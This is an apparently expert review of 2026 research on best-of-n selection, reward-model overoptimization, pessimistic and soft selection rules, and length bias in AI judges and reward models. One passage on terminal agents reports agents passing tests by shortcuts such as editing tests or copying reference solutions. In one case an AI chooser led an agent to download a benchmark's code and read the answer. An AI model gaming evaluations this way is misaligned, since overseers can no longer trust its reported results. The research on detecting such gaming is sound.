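Two studies from November 2026 apply best-of-n to systems that take actions. In both, a selector chooses again at every step, and what happened can be checked afterwards. Their conclusions about "reward hacking" seem to contradict each other mostly because they use the term for different things.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulation predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers deliberately put errors into this second simulation. In one version, object positions were off by around 10 centimetres.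 In two others, the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. The researchers then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulation.

The winner's predicted score became more over-optimistic as the number of candidates grew. In a task that involved placing a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the average predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the same movements' score in the accurate simulation fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although it always did when the accurate simulation was used to choose among 75 candidates.

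The best evidence comes from a comparison by Khattar and colleagues that varied only n. They saved the 75 candidate movements from each decision made with wrong object positions. A selector then chose the most promising movement predicted to be safe, first from only five candidates and then from all 75. The number of decisions in which the chosen movement was actually unsafe rose from 95 to 161. A safety filter based on the same predictions can't remove these cases, because it has already passed them.

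The effect on the robot's overall performance was much milder. Across all 60 tasks and all three kinds of simulation error, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the simulation was accurate. The errors removed almost half of the possible gain. They reduced the safety gain more, with violations falling from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% under an accurate simulation.

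Khattar and colleagues also report some steep declines. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% (41 of 50 attempts) with 30 candidates to 70% (35 of 50) with 75. However, they chose these cases because the effect appeared in them, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size somewhere among so many tasks. The study provides convincing evidence that scores become over-optimistic, but weaker evidence that more candidates eventually make the robot perform worse.

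In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents that carry out computing tasks by typing terminal commands. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight next actions and a stronger model chose which to run. The stronger model couldn't see the tests that would decide whether the agent had passed.

| Model proposing the actions | No selection | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
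|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Choosing among four candidates at every turn can produce a large total divergence, because the divergence from each turn adds up. One choice among four contributes at most 0.64 nats, so an average attempt of about 41 turns could reach 26 nats, compared with 10 in Gao's largest experiment. The comparison is rough, since equal divergences don't mean equal pressure on a score. Pass rates still rose. The chooser was a more capable model than the one proposing actions, and it saw the real result of each command before making its next choice, so its mistakes had less chance to build up. K2-Horizon's dip at eight candidates is weak evidence of overoptimization. It amounts to nine fewer passes in 712 attempts, and more attempts ran out of time because eight candidates take longer to write and compare.

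Bhandari and colleagues then looked for reward hacking, meaning passing the tests through a shortcut such as editing them, copying the reference solution or downloading the answer. Another AI model inspected all 2,300 passing attempts and flagged 17. The rate was 0.9% without selection and 0.7% with it, with nine cases when there were four candidates and four cases when there were eight. Selection doesn't seem to have encouraged cheating, but there are too few cases to rule out a modest change in either direction.

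In the robot study, by contrast, reward hacking means that the selector's score rises without a matching improvement in what the robot does, which can happen without any cheating. If the terminal agent's selector had overrated a sensible-looking but useless command, the attempt would probably have failed, and Bhandari and colleagues checked only attempts that passed. Their 17 cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often selection favours overrated actions. The pass rates are better evidence of that, but they exist only because these tasks come with tests. An agent asked to write a speech could fail in the same way, and there would be no pass rate to show it.

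In one of the 17 cases, the chooser itself led the agent to the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and the chooser picked an action meant to reach the benchmark's public code, reasoning that the expected answer was probably there. Over the next few turns, it chose actions that downloaded the code and read the reference solution.

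## Selection rules that trust the score less

Quality can fall when a selector chooses from too many samples. Researchers disagree about whether this means best-of-n is a poor rule that needs replacing or a good rule that people run with the wrong n. Two theoretical papers that share an author seem to give opposite answers, but they start from different premises, and neither gives a user the right n.

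### Why best-of-n might be the wrong rule

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how close a selection rule can come to an ideal one when the reward model makes mistakes. They assume that every answer has a true quality between 0 and 1, which the reward model estimates, and that the mean squared error of these estimates over the reference model's answers, ε², is small. A reward model can meet this condition and still be badly wrong about rare answers. If one answer in 10,000 has a true quality of 0 but gets a score of 1, and all the other scores are correct, ε² is only 0.0001.

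Their results also depend on coverage, which they measure by comparing the reference model with an ideal model that writes only good answers. Each of the ideal model's answers has a ratio, its probability under the ideal model divided by its probability under the reference model, and C is the average of these ratios. If 5% of the reference model's answers are good and the ideal model writes those in the same proportions, each becomes 20 times as likely and C is 20. A larger C means worse coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection rule, there are cases where the average quality of its chosen answers is at least ¼·ε√C below the ideal model's, provided C is 16 or more. Extra samples can't remove this loss, because the scores don't show where the mistakes are.

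Best-of-n can do worse than that. Leaving out constants, its shortfall is at most

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The part with C shrinks as n grows, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the ideal model's. The part with √n grows, because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely and so can multiply the average squared error by up to n. The best choice of n leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where no n does better. For ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01 instead of 0.001. The problem is that raising n to find rare good answers also gives rare mistakes a better chance of winning.

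Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate setting s for caution:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, score − t) equals s.
3. Give each answer the weight max(0, score − t)/s.
4. Go through a batch of answers, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

In the barking dog example, the four replies score 0.8 for A (earplugs), 2.1 for B (talk to the neighbour), 3.4 for C (keep a log, then call the council) and 1.2 for D (the stock sympathy). If the model writes only these replies, equally often, then with s = 1 the threshold t is 0.9, and the rule returns C 62.5% of the time, B 30%, D 7.5% and A never. With s = 0.25 it always returns C, and with s = 3 it returns C only 38% of the time. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of t more precise but doesn't make the rule favour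 the top score more strongly.

This is why the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. For any fixed s and a large enough n, the shortfall stays below a fixed multiple of

ε√C + s·C + ε²/s.

Setting s to ε/√C makes all three parts equal and achieves the best attainable result, up to a constant. But a user can't compute this setting because they don't know ε or C.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule with small models and several reward models. When Mistral-7B answered grade-school maths questions and a weak reward model chose among 8,192 answers, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 12% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 4%. With the best reward model, best-of-n did better, raising accuracy by 64% compared with 53% for the pessimistic rule. The comparison favours the pessimistic rule because Huang and colleagues used the best s they found but kept best-of-n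 at 8,192 samples.

These tasks couldn't show the theoretical advantage because their answers are simply right or wrong. Every right answer then needs the same boost, and Huang and colleagues prove that well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case. Their one open-ended test used 128 chat prompts with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the results were too noisy to show which rule was better.

### Why it might only need tuning

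Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They replace average quality with the win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh sample, counting ties as half. They replace squared error with pairwise error, e, the rate at which the reward model and true quality disagree about which of two random answers is better.

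Under these premises, the shortfall of best-of-n again has two sources: an error of at most about n·e·log(1/e), which grows with n, and the share of the ideal model's distribution that n samples can't reproduce, which shrinks as n grows. Sriraman and Block prove that every selection rule faces essentially this trade-off in the worst case, so best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It still gets worse when n is too large.

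The conclusion changes because finding a rare, exceptionally good answer barely raises the win rate. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has quality 1 and all the others are below 0.1. A selector that finds it improves average quality at least tenfold. But if the selector was already returning answers that beat 99% of the others, its win rate rises by only one percentage point. The cases Huang and colleagues construct against best-of-n depend on rare answers like this.

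Either measure of error can also be large while the other is small. Multiplying every correct score by ten leaves the pairwise error at zero, since the ranking doesn't change, but can make the squared error enormous. Adding a tiny random error to the scores of answers of nearly equal quality keeps the squared error tiny but makes the ranking among those answers almost random. The theorems therefore don't contradict each other. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error can't guarantee a small loss in average quality, so their result doesn't justify best-of-n by the standard Huang and colleagues use. They also show that, by the win-rate standard, the pessimistic rule can be worse than a simpler alternative by an arbitrarily large factor.

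For essays and advice, the pairwise premises are closer to how developers work, because people say which of two replies they prefer and nobody observes a numerical quality. Average quality only makes sense if someone can say how much better one reply is than another. But a win rate doesn't measure how bad the bad answers are. A selector that returns an excellent reply 95% of the time and a harmful one 5% of the time has a win rate of nearly 95%, whether the harm is a wasted morning or a lost court case. I would use the win rate for matters of taste, such as the tone of a letter, and worry about average quality for advice people will act on. Both papers also assume each prompt has one true ranking of answers, although two people with noisy neighbours may rank the same four replies differently.

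Sriraman and Block's simpler alternative keeps the top 1/M of the answers by score and returns one of those at random. This makes any answer at most about M times as likely as it was from the model alone, however large the pool. In the earlier example, 1% of replies cite an invented law, always get the top score and have a quality of −2. With a very large pool and M = 10, this rule picks an invented law 10% of the time, and its picks have an average quality of about 0.95, while best-of-n never averages above 0.80.

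With M = 50, however, invented laws make up half of the answers it keeps, and average quality drops to about −0.06, slightly worse than a random reply. The user no longer has to worry about n but has to choose M, still without the information that choosing n required. Sriraman and Block acknowledge this, and expect best-of-n to remain the usual method where people don't need protection against a large n.

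### Choosing at random in favour of high scores

Khalaf and colleagues formally define inference-time reward hacking for selection methods with one setting, where raising the setting raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is a value of the setting beyond which average true quality is always lower than at that value. The largest such value is the hacking threshold, which is 11 samples in the invented-law example. The definition concerns averages, so it can't be used to classify a single answer as hacked.

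Soft best-of-n is one way to stay below the threshold. It draws n answers and picks answer i with probability proportional to exp(λ × score of i). At λ = 0 every answer in the pool is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the four replies about the dog, λ = 1 gives C a 69% chance and A a 5% chance. A user can keep a large pool and lower λ to limit how strongly the score affects the choice.

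Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs ordinary best-of-n but sets the number of samples to one plus a Poisson random variable. The result comes within 0.007 nats of the distribution with the highest average score for a given KL divergence. It therefore raises the score efficiently, but this is useful only while the score tracks quality. Huang and colleagues point out that distributions of this kind can miss their guarantee at every setting, because they weight answers exponentially in the score, while the pessimistic rule's weights grow only in proportion to it.

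To find the right setting, Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, ranks them by proxy score, and looks for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes expected quality. For best-of-n, this means solving

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

where Q(u) is again the average quality at rank u. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that rank and true quality have zero correlation among the answers the rule returns. The method assumes that quality has a single peak, which isn't always true.

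In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy score correct except among the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower true quality. From about 50 samples on, soft best-of-n with the best λ scored around 10% higher in true quality than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a gold model, AlpacaRM. Soft best-of-n again stayed at its peak quality where ordinary best-of-n declined. When the proxy disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the score. But these results show how well the rules work after being tuned against the true scores, and Khalaf and colleagues say that needing such scores is a main limitation of their method.

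### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat answers with the same score alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of answers that look unlike what the reference model usually writes, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on such answers. They consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative because it penalizes good unusual answers along with bad ones.

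The method uses the numbers that one of the reward model's middle layers computes for each answer. A small second network learns to predict those numbers from ordinary answers by the reference model, without labels. Its predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of answer and less accurate for strange ones. The selector subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

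The table shows the accuracy of answers from Llama 3.2 3B, first at the best n and then at n = 512. The researchers trained the small network only on grade-school maths. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks outside that subject.

| Rule | Grade-school maths | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
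| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on grade-school maths, about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard and only about a quarter of it on MATH-500. The selector in the last row uses the penalty alone, so it picks the most familiar-looking answer without any measure of quality. Yet on the two harder benchmarks it beats every rule that uses the reward model, which was evidently doing harm there. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, while the penalty pushed that answer down to 996th, probably because it didn't follow the required format.

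Some of the gain may therefore come from formatting, which matters a lot when a program has to find the final number. Familiarity could be a poor guide for advice, since the reply that offers only sympathy for the barking is extremely familiar. It could also be a poor guide for short stories, since a good one should be unusual in some respects. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work on safety and alignment tasks too, but they tested it only on reasoning.

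The weight on the penalty also affects accuracy. On grade-school maths at n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2, 81.0% with 0.8 and 79.8% with 1, which means using the penalty alone, so a fairly wide range of weights worked well. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, the penalty alone gave twice the accuracy of combining it with the reward model. Yu and colleagues note that the best weight depends on how unreliable the reward model is, which they could see only because they had the answer keys.

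### Letting many small contests vote

When an imperfect reward model picks from a pool, the result depends partly on luck. Suppose repeated runs of best-of-n on one maths problem return 12 in 45% of runs, 15 in 30% and 18 in 25%, and the correct answer is 12. A single run is right less than half the time, but a user who knew these percentages would always choose 12.

*Majority of the Bests*, by Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), estimates such percentages from one pool. The method draws a small set of m answers from the pool, putting each back before drawing the next, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring one. It repeats this about 10,000 times and returns the final answer it recorded most often. The model generates no new text, so the method adds very little computation.

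The sets have to be smaller than the pool. If the set size m equalled the number of answers in the pool, the highest-scoring answer would appear in about 63% of the sets and win each time, so the vote would pick the same answer as best-of-n. To choose m without labels, Rakhsha and colleagues try a series of sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and take the size at which the estimated percentages change least from one step to the next. Using the square root of the pool size worked about as well.

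With 128 answers per question, the method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, model and reward model. Its largest gain on MATH500 was with Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy rose from 51.6% to 62.9%. A plain majority vote, which ignores the reward model, reached 60.7%, so most of that gain came from voting. With another model and reward model, the method scored 70.0%, compared with 66.4% for a plain vote and 64.0% for best-of-n, so the reward model's scores do add some accuracy.

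The vote fails when the most common pick is wrong. If 15 were the correct answer in the example above, best-of-n would still find it 30% of the time, but the vote almost never would. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly. All four replies about the dog are different, so each would collect only its own votes and the highest-scoring one would win, as in best-of-n.

### Improving the scorer instead

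If errors in the score cause the trouble, another response is to reduce them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this without training a new model. A typical judge gives a single whole-number grade, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, 27% of comparisons ended in ties. But the judge also computes a probability for every possible grade. It might give one attempt a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 16, and another a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 14. Both get a written grade of 15, but their probability-weighted averages are 15.4 and 14.6.

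Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed attempt at the same task. They tried three changes:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 possible grades instead of using one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Grade 16 times instead of once | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Combine three separate criteria instead of using any one of them | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

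The method also reduces the number of comparisons. Each candidate is first compared with two others, appearing first in the prompt once and second once, so that a preference for one position tends to cancel out. The few leaders are then compared with all the other candidates. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. Attempts chosen with the full method passed 86.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2.

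These gains are useful and compatible with any of the cautious rules, but averaging more grades removes only random error. If a judge scores the longer of two essays higher every time, the average of 16 grades will still favor the longer one. Separate criteria might help if one of them dealt with padding. For terminal tasks, the criteria only break down a goal everyone shares, which is that the command has to work. But for a story, choosing whether to grade originality or clarity already settles much of what counts as good.

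Improving the scorer also doesn't determine when to stop sampling. Even a judge that ranks 80% of random pairs correctly has a pairwise error e of 0.2, so n·e reaches 1 at five samples. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so Sriraman and Block's upper bound guarantees nothing from five samples on. In practice, many scorers of about this accuracy keep helping well beyond five samples, but you can't tell which ones from the theorem.

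### Choosing the setting without seeing quality

A user still has to choose n, s, M, λ or the weight on a penalty, and can't rely on the proxy score to do so because it keeps rising after quality has started to fall. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) illustrates this with three models whose answers to grade-school maths questions are scored by the same reward model. It proposes a statistical method for estimating the true quality that best-of-n would achieve at each n, even when a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities of its model's answers. Such a method can get more out of a limited number of quality ratings, but it still needs someone to provide them.

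*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones, and uses only the scores to estimate the risk of drawing too many samples. This works when the scores form two separate groups, with the correct answers in the higher one. The paper leaves other cases to future work, including those where incorrect answers score higher on average. Essays don't divide into correct and incorrect ones, and if their scores form a single smooth hump, its shape doesn't show whether the highest-scoring essays are the best or just the most padded.

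The remaining option is to collect ratings from people, and many are needed. If readers prefer the picks of best-of-16 to those of best-of-64 in 52% of comparisons, a researcher needs about 2,500 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence. Rating random answers is especially wasteful, since at n = 500 half of all picks come from the top 0.14% of the ranking. Rating the answers a selector would return at several values of n makes more sense. Even then, the result is an average over prompts. The best n for questions about noise law may be far too low for birthday poems, and Huang and colleagues warn that the safe number for an individual prompt may be impossible to know.

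Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a judge or a larger reward model that takes more compute for this calibration. The extra compute is manageable, and the second scorer will catch errors made only by the scorer used for selection. But as with a gold model, errors that both scorers make will be counted as quality, and the calibration may then recommend a larger n than readers would want.

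## Length bias in judges and reward models

Length bias is the most familiar error that two scorers can share. Many judges and reward models prefer the longer of two answers, and so do many people. Zheng and colleagues reported this verbosity bias in 2023, when language models had just started judging chat assistants. Some models still reward padding, some barely react to it, and a few recent reward models penalize it enough to score a short wrong answer above a long right one.

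### When a preference for length is a bias

A scorer has a length bias if it gives equally good answers different scores because of their length. When a judge compares two equally good answers of different lengths, its bias is the probability that it picks the longer one minus the probability that it picks the shorter one.

It is hard to tell whether two answers are "equally good". In the barking dog example, the reward model gives 3.4 to C, which has 26 words, and 0.8 to A, which has four. C also contains more advice, so its higher score isn't evidence of length bias. A better test would be to pad B, the suggestion to talk to the neighbour: "Barking early in the morning can be a real problem. One thing you could consider doing is talking to your neighbour about it. It is quite possible that they are out at six and do not know that the dog barks." The advice is the same, so if the score rises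 from 2.1 to 2.6, the extra 0.5 is length bias, unless the reader values the gentler tone.

The right length also depends on the prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, has annotators rate an answer's verbosity against what the prompt calls for. Under its guidelines, replying "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while restating the question and adding a reason is verbose. But extra words count as verbose whether they add repetition or insight, so a high verbosity rating doesn't show that the length was unjustified.

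Equally good pairs are rare in real data, so researchers often use pairs in which people have marked the better answer. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and two judges then compared the same pairs:

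| Judge | Right when the better answer is longer (60 pairs) | Right when it is shorter (40 pairs) | Accuracy gap | Times it picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 54 (90%) | 24 (60%) | 30 points | 70 |
| Y | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 0 points | 56 |

The two judges have almost the same overall accuracy, at 78% and 80%. Judge Y also picks the longer answer more than half the time, but only because the longer answer is usually better. It picks the longer answer less often than people do, because its random mistakes pull its rate towards 50%.

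The accuracy gap is computed as if people's verdicts were correct, so a judge that copies them perfectly has a gap of zero even if people overrate length. A gap can also have causes other than length bias. For instance, pairs in which the shorter answer is better may be harder to judge.

### Why a raw correlation proves little

Counting how often the longer answer wins, or correlating length with score, is much easier than measuring length bias itself, but neither separates length bias from quality. If the longer answers in a dataset are better on average, an accurate judge will also favour them. In that case, a correlation of zero could mean that the judge penalises length.

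*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correlation between length and score has the opposite sign to the effect of adding length. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, the scores of a recent model, Skywork-Llama-8B, have a correlation of 0.27 with length. Yet when the researchers lengthened correct answers while keeping them correct, the model tended to give them lower scores.

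Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a common statistical model of judging. Leaving out the effect of answer order, the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b is

σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b)),

where θ is quality, x is length, c is the strength of the length bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If we add δx to every answer's quality and subtract δ from c, every probability stays the same. Suppose a long answer with x = 1 beats a short one with x = 0 in 73% of comparisons, which means that the expression in brackets equals 1. The long answer might be better by 1 with no bias at work. The two might be equally good, with a bias of 1. Or the long answer might be worse by 1, with a bias of 2. Xu and colleagues checked 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, and even 26 times as many comparisons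 revealed nothing about which explanation was right.

Separating quality from bias requires outside information, such as trusted quality ratings or the same content written at two lengths. Two versions with the same content are equal in quality, so any preference between them is due to how they are written.

Tests of this kind can give a very different result from a raw correlation. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preferences. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, had expanded the original answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. The last column shows how often the judge picked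 the expanded answer, minus how often it picked the original.

| Judge | Raw correlation on MT-Bench | Preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The two negative values may be due to chance, since −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs. The studies also gave their judges different instructions, and Norman and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for others. Still, a correlation of 0.0011 is not enough to conclude that padding has no effect on Llama's judgments.

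Soumik also paired 25 complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This proves little about Llama, because a rule that always picked the longer answer would also pass the test. But it shows that GPT-4o and Claude, which did not favour padded answers, can detect when a longer answer is more complete.

Making answers the same length is another option, but it may change their content. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries to within 10% of a target length. After that, the longer summary won about 57% of the time, and winners were about one word longer on average, down from 13 or 14. Length, or something that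 comes with it, clearly caused much of the original preference. But a summary that loses 13 words may also lose a fact, which a judge should take into account.

### Where the bias comes from

Part of the bias comes from the preference data used to train reward models. Training usually adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the observed preferences, σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other). Suppose a reward model has no other basis for ranking the two answers in some pairs, but people preferred the longer one in 60% of them. The best fit scores the longer answer higher by d, where σ(d) = 0.6, so d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This bonus for length is a sensible guess for the training data, but those data don't establish whether people liked the length itself or the useful details that often came with it.

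Instructions can have a similar effect on judges that weren't trained specifically to judge. Zou and colleagues point out that common judging prompts ask for "depth, and level of detail" alongside accuracy. A judge can assess detail just by reading the answer, but it may lack the knowledge to assess accuracy.

Experiments by Zou and colleagues suggest that length is often a proxy for information. They gave judges a question about an image and two answers, and counted an answer as more informative if it went further beyond a minimal reply, for example by adding explanations, facts or context. On one benchmark, people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs. GPT-4o agreed with them in 85.3% of those pairs, but in only 26.3% of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. That gap of 59.0 points compares with 32.9 points for length. Among pairs of nearly equal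 length, the information gap was still 44.6 points.

In one case, the question was about the name of a park, which wasn't visible in the photo. The judge preferred an answer that invented a name, although the same model, when asked directly, correctly replied that it couldn't tell. A reward model that gives high scores to replies containing invented noise laws makes much the same mistake.

Zou and colleagues then had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one, and compare each original with the merged version. This reduced GPT-4o's length gap from 32.9 points to 20.3, although the procedure did not target length. Part of the apparent preference for longer answers seems to have been a preference for details that had not been checked against the image.

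Xu and colleagues found something similar without images. They built answers from true and false statements, and in some answers they added clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o mini always picked the one with the added clauses, but it penalised obvious filler. A judge's reaction to a longer answer therefore depends on whether the extra words look like substance, as well as on how many there are.

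Padding also takes a language model almost no effort, since it can produce a second page in seconds. Length used to be at least weak evidence of effort, because someone who sends two pages of advice has usually put more work into it than someone who sends two lines. In *MTalk-Bench*, a test of spoken conversations, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models gave longer answers in later turns, with proportionally less new information. On their measure of content density, GPT-4o Realtime fell from 98.8 in the first turn to 77.5 in the third. People's answers also became less dense in later turns.

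### Recent reward models and judges

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school maths. Each question had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wordy version of that answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). They compared how often a reward model preferred each of the two correct answers to the incorrect one. Without a length bias, the two rates should be equal.

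All five reward models had a statistically significant difference. An older one, based on the DeBERTa model, couldn't tell correct from incorrect answers of ordinary length, but it often chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models, trained on data prepared to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, h, from which its last step computes the score. They averaged these lists over the wordy correct answers and subtracted the average over the concise ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p associated with wordiness. For each new answer, they then computed the score from

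h − (p·h)p

instead of h, so that the score no longer responded to differences along p. This reduces the bias whichever way it goes.

The correction shrank the bias in the controlled test, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also had the reward models choose among 64 answers to each of 512 everyday requests, using a direction computed from other everyday requests. The average size of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same request fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and length-adjusted win rates improved for four of the five models. When the models chose among 64 answers to maths problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias evidently wasn't the main reason for wrong choices there.

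Other biases were harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured responses that agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions where they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Removing a single direction couldn't fix this without also making the models less likely to favour responses that agreed with users who were right. The reward models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models.

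The best evidence on judges from late 2026 comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which tested five judges from that year on 500 maths and science questions: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each question came with two answers meant to be equally correct, one clearer than the other, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a padded version of each. The researchers counted how many verdicts changed with the padding and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the original prompt again. They call a judge biased if the difference is reliably above 5 in 100.

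All five judges were biased against the better answer when it was padded, but none were biased when the worse answer was padded. An earlier benchmark had padded only the worse answer, so it couldn't detect a bias against padding. This evidence suggests that current judges tend to favor brevity, at least when they compare short answers to factual questions.

Some of the changed verdicts may not have been mistakes. The judges were told to ignore length, but the better answer was better only because it was clearer, and padding can make an answer less clear. The test could also miss a preference for length that is too weak to make a judge choose the worse answer.

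Evidence on long texts is thinner. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, whose answers average about 9,250 tokens, compared with about 194 in MT-Bench. On the benchmark's creative-writing pairs, judges with no extra guidance agreed with the reference preferences between 51% and 64% of the time, with GPT-5.2 at 53%. These figures don't show whether length caused the errors. But if a judge can barely tell which story is better, even a small bias towards length could decide its choice, so results from short maths answers may not carry over.

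### People like longer answers too

A judge that prefers longer answers may just be reflecting human taste if people prefer them too. Du and colleagues compared human and AI preferences for spoken answers. For each evaluator, they subtracted how often it picked the shorter answer from how often it picked the longer one.

| Evaluator | Picked the longer answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | +12.9 points |
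| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | +17.3 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | +14.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | +4.1 points |

Du and colleagues conclude that AI judges overvalue length much more than people do, but the table doesn't support this. Only Qwen's preference for longer answers is more than two points above people's, and the uncertainty ranges for Qwen and people overlap. Gemini's preference is much weaker than people's. The table also reports preference rates rather than accuracy gaps, so it doesn't show whether the longer answers were better. A judge might match people's overall rate and still choose the longer answer when the shorter one is better.

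A large sample of human votes suggests a modest preference for longer answers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. After they adjusted for formatting, language and which models wrote the answers, a length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even chance into about 52%. Bold text (11.0%) and varied vocabulary (16.8%) had stronger associations.

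LMArena, a similar site, had already added a comparable adjustment, called style control, to its ranking in 2024. Zilinskas and colleagues note that style control changed the ranking but couldn't show whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Their own adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the new order measured ability better. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between the typical length of ten models' answers and their human ratings, which style control lowered only to 0.72. The models that wrote more may have been better, or the adjustment may have missed part of what people liked about long answers.

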